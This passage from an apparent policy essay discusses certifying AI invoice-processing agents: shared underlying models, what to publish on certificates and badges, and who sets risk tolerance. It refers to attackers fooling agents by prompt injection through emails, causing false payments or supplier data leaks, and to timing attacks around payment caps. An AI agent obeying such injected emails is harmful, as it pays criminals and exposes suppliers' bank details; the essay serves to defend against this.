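Changing vendors would not necessarily help. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026), which discusses insurers' own use of AI, points out that two vendors' services may rely on the same model. Invoice agents from different vendors may also share one. Sharing has an advantage too, because one fix by the model's provider can protect every company that installs it.

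A certifier cannot calculate the total risk from one customer's agent, but it can name the model and provider on every certificate. An insurer or regulator could then count how many certified companies depend on each model. If all 1,000 companies had the same payment cap and reconciled as often, their combined loss from false payments in one attack could not exceed £40 million, but there would be no such limit on their combined loss from leaks.

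### How much of the certificate to publish

A public list of limits could help attackers. A criminal who read the invoice company's certificate would know to keep each false invoice to £5,000 and to start just after a reconciliation. The £40,000 limit already allows for an attacker who knows both, so publishing these details might make an attack more likely but would not raise the worst case. Nothing limits a leak of supplier data, and saying so publicly could attract criminals to this company in particular.

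The certifier could give the full certificate only to the company and its insurer, and publish a shorter one for the vendor's product. The public version would leave out the company's settings, its reconciliation times and any emails that fooled the agent. It would still warn buyers that nobody has bounded the risk of a leak. Attackers would learn little from this warning, because they already know language models are vulnerable to prompt injection.

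### Buyers who read only the badge

Many buyers may never read even a short certificate. In the Cyber Essentials survey, almost half of certified organisations spent less time checking suppliers that held the certificate. A certifier could print the main limits on the badge, for example "False payments: capped by the customer. Supplier data: no bound". Few vendors would choose to display such a badge if their competitors could show a plain logo, so large customers or insurers would probably have to require it.

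Software could enforce some of the certificate without anybody reading it. Shakhovska and colleagues designed their format to be machine-readable, and the invoice company's payment software could check the model version and cap before each payment. But no software can make the company's leaders take an abstention seriously. Srivastava hypothesises that organisations can complete R-BED's records at an acceptable cost and that doing so will change at least one decision, but nobody has tested this.

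### Who decides what is tolerable

A certifier has no authority to decide how much a company should be willing to lose. The World Economic Forum leaves risk tolerance to an organisation's leaders, and accepts that some will adopt AI early while others are more cautious. This is a good reason to leave the overall verdict off the certificate. The certifier can state, for example, that false payments cannot exceed £40,000, and each company can compare that figure with its own tolerance.

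The certifier still has to make some judgements, such as testing for 20 days and using 95% confidence. The certificate should state these judgements so that a more cautious company can ask for a longer test or a stricter bound.

The company's suppliers would bear much of the harm from a leak, so their tolerance matters as well as the company's. R-BED lets an organisation prohibit some harms outright, whatever the business benefit. If the company has promised suppliers that it will keep their bank details confidential, its leaders cannot accept the risk of a leak on the suppliers' behalf, even if a certifier measures that risk accurately.
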